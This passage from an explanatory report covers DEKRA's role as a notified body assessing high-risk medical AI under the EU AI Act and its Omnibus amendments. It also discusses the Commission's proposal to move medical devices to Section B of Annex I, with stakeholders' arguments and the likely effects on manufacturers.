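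The requirements on independence and advice resemble those in the MDR. DEKRA may find it harder to prove that it meets the one on staff. Both DEKRA companies received their MDR designations in 2019, five years before the AI Act became law, so the original assessments cannot have checked its exact requirements. A later re-assessment may have covered AI skills, or the authority might accept evidence of competence in medical software. DEKRA's *EU AI Act Accreditation* page does not mention any such check. It is therefore plausible that both companies are allowed to assess high-risk AI, but DEKRA has not shown publicly that they meet the condition.

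It is also unclear how long the power lasts. Recital 18 of the Omnibus gives a period of 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end the power in late January 2028, about six months before the high-risk requirements start to apply. Article 43(3) contains no end date and only requires notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

If the power ends after 18 months, DEKRA could lose it before the law requires any manufacturer to have an AI Act assessment. If Article 43(3) alone governs, DEKRA could continue to assess AI while it waits for a decision, provided it applies on time. The second reading has the stronger basis, because a recital cannot add an expiry date that the article lacks. However, Annex XIV, added by the Omnibus and also binding, allows only bodies designated under the AI Act to assess high-risk AI systems. Article 43(3) may be an exception to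 that rule, but a court might have to decide.

The uncertainty matters because designation can be slow. Some bodies waited two years under the device laws. If DEKRA GmbH applied on the last permitted day and waited as long, it would be designated in January 2030. On the stricter reading, it could not assess new high-risk devices for the first year and a half in which they required assessment. The wait may be shorter for an existing notified body, since Article 29(4) lets it reuse documents from its device designation.

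Manufacturers could be affected even earlier. If the manufacturer of the nodule program applied in September 2027 and the assessment took 14 months, it would run past both January and August 2028. Before signing a contract, the manufacturer should ask DEKRA whether the assessment will cover the AI Act and what will happen if DEKRA's power lapses.

### The application and the new codes

The Omnibus provides for a single application and a joint assessment for bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law. Existing notified bodies can also use this procedure, but only if the product law provides for it. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, so one application from DEKRA B.V. would cover both its MDR and IVDR work. DEKRA GmbH is a separate notified body and would need its own designation. Where the single procedure is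 available, the authority that handles a body's device designation also handles the application, unless the member state chooses another.

A designation under the AI Act will have its own codes, listed in Annex XIV. AIP codes identify the product law, and AIH codes identify the type of AI. The examples below show how they could apply.

| Product | AIP code | AIH code |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule program | AIP 0111, MDR | AIH 0204, images and video |
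| Implanted defibrillator with a learned model | AIP 0111, MDR | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| Program that looks for cancer in tissue images | AIP 0112, IVDR | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Program that drafts diagnostic reports with a generative model | AIP 0111, MDR | AIH 0301, generative AI |

Manufacturers can learn more from the new codes than from the device software codes, which Team-NB had proposed using instead. An AIH code will show whether an authority has found the notified body competent for a particular kind of AI.

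### The biometric accreditation

On 10 March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council, RvA, granted the accreditation. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions, or sort them into categories by physical or behavioural traits.

None of this covers the nodule program. Biometric systems have their own AIB codes and are high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists them as sensitive uses. The nodule program is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs a notified body, so its code would be AIP 0111. Some products could belong to both groups, such as a medical program that infers a patient's emotions from facial expressions, but under Article 43(3) they still follow the MDR procedure. DEKRA lists AI for medical devices as a separate service.

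DEKRA announced that it is "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated this. That wording is misleading even for biometric systems. Under RvA's *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), accreditation can support an application to become a notified body, but the national authority still has to designate the applicant.

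The announcement does not name the DEKRA company that holds the accreditation. It is most likely DEKRA B.V., which DEKRA's list of Dutch accreditations shows as holding RvA accreditation C001 for product certification. The list does not mention the AI Act, however, so this would need to be checked against RvA's published scope for C001. The accreditation may also be temporary. BSI, a competing certification group, described its own RvA accreditation for biometric AI that way, but DEKRA's announcement does not state whether DEKRA's accreditation is temporary.

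Neither DEKRA's announcement nor its AI Act page mentions a notification under the Act. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the Act and the activities each may carry out, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page. A notified body has the same number under every EU law, so manufacturers can search the list for DEKRA's numbers, 0124 and 0344.

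## The proposal to end direct application of the AI Act to medical devices

The high-risk requirements of the AI Act may never apply directly to the nodule program. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the Act, and the Parliament and the Council are still considering the plan. If it took effect before 2 August 2028, DEKRA would assess the program only under the MDR, including any AI requirements the Commission had added to device law by then.

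### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025; COM(2025) 1023) is mainly a reform of device law. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), describes it as part of a package on health and competitiveness. The move to Section B takes up one short article. The Commission's reason for the move is that applying the AI Act alongside the MDR or IVDR could create overlapping requirements and stifle innovation. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, and its estimate of more than €3 billion in yearly savings covers the whole reform.

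Section B is not a complete exemption. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, these provisions still apply to high-risk AI in Section B products:

- Article 6(1), the high-risk test
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend other product laws, such as those on vehicles and aviation
- Article 112, on the Commission's regular reviews of the Act
- Article 57, on supervised test environments, but only where the product law has taken over the high-risk requirements

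None of these requires a manufacturer to check its training data or build a log, so those duties would have to come from device law. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission change the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. The Commission could also use implementing acts or common specifications, which set out technical details.

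Under a new Article 5(8), the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's high-risk requirements whenever it made such rules for high-risk AI. It could copy the logging duty into the MDR, and the manufacturer of the nodule program would then build much the same log as under the AI Act. It could also impose a weaker duty or none. The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot force the Commission to write one, and neither paragraph sets a deadline.

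### The comparison with machinery

The AI Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B. An industrial robot that uses a learned model to stop when a person comes close can still count as high-risk, but its manufacturer's duties come from machinery law. Under Section A, the manufacturer would have had to meet the AI Act's rules on data, logging and human oversight directly.

Machinery law already covers some of these products. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety and whose behaviour can evolve, and this requirement does not depend on the AI Act.

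Notified bodies would also continue to assess medical devices, but the MDR has no rule specific to machine learning. After a move to Section B, DEKRA's assessment of AI would depend on general safety requirements, voluntary documents such as the notified bodies' questionnaire, and anything the Commission added later.

### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

The Parliament took up the idea in early 2026 while working on the AI Omnibus. Health Action International's campaign paper *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised amendments from two committees that would have deleted Section A and put medical devices in Section B. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomed the position the Parliament then adopted, under which notified bodies would check the AI requirements as part of the MDR and IVDR assessment.

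The Parliament and the Council reached a different agreement on 7 May 2026. They kept medical devices in Section A, according to the *Healthcare and Life Sciences* page of the law firm Gleiss Lutz. As a compromise, they let the Commission limit duties that overlap with device law. The Parliament had favoured handling AI within device law, so the resistance presumably came from the Council.

The Omnibus compromise and the December proposal, COM(2025) 1023, differ most in what happens if the Commission does nothing. Under the compromise, every high-risk requirement applies to the nodule program from August 2028 unless the Commission limits it. Under the proposal, none would apply directly, and the Commission would have to act to bring any of them into device law.

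The May agreement settled only the Omnibus. COM(2025) 1023 is a separate bill, and its article on the AI Act remained under discussion, although Gleiss Lutz took the agreement to mean that the Commission's plan would not go ahead.

### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

The Parliament's public health committee (SANT) voted on the bill on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The two accounts suggest that the move to Section B survived in some form. The exact wording matters because a deadline for the Commission or a stronger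 phrase than "take into account" would address much of the criticism.

Before the law can change, the full Parliament must back the committee's position and then agree on a text with the Council. The Council could again resist the move to Section B. The two institutions could also drop that article and adopt the rest of the reform.

Under the Commission's text, some provisions apply as soon as the law enters into force and others apply later. If the move took effect in 2029, manufacturers would have to meet the AI Act's requirements in August 2028 and could stop a year later.

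### The arguments for and against

MedTech Europe argues that specialised notified bodies should check AI requirements within the existing device assessment. DIHK (2026), which represents German chambers of commerce, also says the AI Act adds complexity and overlapping rules for software. The AI Act already allows one assessment under both laws, which partly addresses these concerns. Some duplication would remain, because DEKRA needs a second designation and the two laws treat planned changes to a model differently. The case for a single framework is therefore stronger on these points than on duplicate audits.

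MedTech Europe also reads the Parliament's position on the Omnibus as keeping human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging intact. COM(2025) 1023 does not guarantee this.

Health Action International objects that medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations. It also rejects "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in the MDR and IVDR as a solution. Under the Commission's text, the label would still determine when Article 5(8) applies and which notified bodies need AI expertise. But the label alone would not require the manufacturer of the nodule program to examine its training data for bias.

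The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objects to the discretion the Commission would gain. It rejects the phrase "take into account" because that wording would also permit weaker requirements, and it wants the AI Act's requirements fully integrated into the MDR if they no longer apply directly. The Commission may need flexibility in how it writes the rules, so that it can adapt general AI requirements to devices as different as pacemakers and imaging software, but that does not explain why it should be free to write no rules at all.

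The association also wants Article 5(8) to name human oversight and the duties of those who use AI systems. The second request addresses a real gap. The AI Act requires a hospital to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but Article 5(8) refers to a part of the Act that does not include this duty. The MDR's Annex I sets requirements for devices, so it is not an obvious place for a hospital's staffing duties. The manufacturer might design the nodule program so that a radiologist can remove a mark, but no AI rule would require the hospital to train anyone to do so.

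In the English version of its paper, the German Medical Association (2026) asks that the proposal not take effect until device-specific AI rules are in force. If the proposal took effect in June 2028 and the Commission's rules in 2030, manufacturers would go more than a year past the AI Act's planned start date without a legal duty to keep an automatic log. The MDR would still require evidence that the program was safe and worked, so the gap would affect only the AI requirements.

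The European Patients' Forum says simplification must not weaken AI oversight or the monitoring of devices after sale. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, sets out the changes it wants in *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026).

TÜV-Verband's warning about the committee vote also covered the loss of independent checks. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists keeping recertification among its aims. Testing companies, including DEKRA, earn money from recertification, so they have a commercial reason to defend it. The warning may still be right, but evidence of faults that recertification had caught would make it more persuasive. DEKRA may not share TÜV-Verband's position, and it took no side on the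 new time limits for notified bodies in its paper about them.

### What would change for DEKRA

The table compares the present rules with the reform as the Commission proposed it. The committee's changes could alter the last column.

| DEKRA's work | If the reform fails | If the reform passes as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI requirements | The AI Act applies directly from 2 August 2028 | The MDR or IVDR applies, with any AI rules the Commission adds |
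| Permission to assess high-risk AI | DEKRA must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028 | Device designation, plus four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act |
| Software classes | Rule 11 stays the same | Some software moves to a lower class |
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No general time limit, with periodic reviews based on risk |
| Surveillance audits | Every year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
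| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only when there is a specific reason |

The four paragraphs of Article 31 already apply under Article 43(3) of the AI Act. DEKRA would still have to prove that its staff understand AI, but as part of its MDR or IVDR designation. Whether its temporary power ends in January 2028 would matter much less for medical devices.

TMF (2026), a German association for medical research, notes that the Commission wants more software to fall into lower classes. If the nodule program moved from class IIb to IIa, it would still need DEKRA to assess it. A program that moved from class IIa to I usually would not, so it would stop being high-risk under the AI Act. The new classes could therefore remove the AI Act's high-risk requirements from some programs even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

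For most class IIb devices, DEKRA would review the technical documentation of one representative device from each group with a similar purpose and technology. For class IIa, one device would represent a whole category. If a company had twenty class IIb imaging programs in four groups, DEKRA would review four files. It now continues sampling during surveillance, but under the proposal it would review other files later only if monitoring data raised concerns. This approach can miss faults in machine-learning software, because two neural networks can have the same purpose and design but different training data, and one may fail on a scanner that the other handles well.

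The reform would help manufacturers that update their models. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need prior approval, those that need only notification, and those that need neither. Where appropriate, DEKRA and the manufacturer would agree on a plan for future changes. The manufacturer could then retrain the nodule program each year within agreed limits, with a basis in the MDR itself. If DEKRA GmbH and the manufacturer could not agree on how to handle a change, either could take the dispute to the ZLG, which would have 90 days to decide. Without the reform, manufacturers would still depend on the MDCG's non-binding guidance.

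A certificate with no end date would save a manufacturer the cost of renewal, but renewal gives DEKRA a fixed occasion to check whether old test data still represent current patients and scanners. The periodic reviews would have to serve that purpose instead. *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics/Simplification* (2026), an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for clear and harmonised rules on these reviews. It also warns that remote audits, which the reform would permit, can miss problems such as departures from the documented process. Remote audits may suit a software company better than a factory, since auditors can inspect training records and release logs on a screen, but they would find it harder to judge remotely how people at a labelling firm work.

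DEKRA would have to discount its fees by at least 50% for micro-enterprises and at least 25% for small enterprises. Both could postpone payment until DEKRA had finished the assessment. This could create a new conflict of interest, because a start-up that fails to get its certificate may be unable to pay. The Commission could also set the level and structure of fees. The European Economic and Social Committee insists that higher fees must not cancel out the savings from simpler rules.

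The proposal would end the full re-assessment of DEKRA every five years. The national authority would assess each DEKRA company every year, and experts from the Commission and other member states would join at least every second year, which is more often than now. DEKRA would pay fees for this monitoring. The reform would also reduce DEKRA's own checks on many manufacturers.

If the Parliament and the Council adopted the reform but kept medical devices in Section A, DEKRA would have fewer device files to read and would still need designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer that applies to DEKRA in 2027 may not know which rules will apply when the assessment ends. A prudent manufacturer would record the origin of its scans, the labellers' qualifications and the checks for bias from the start, because those records would be difficult to reconstruct later.
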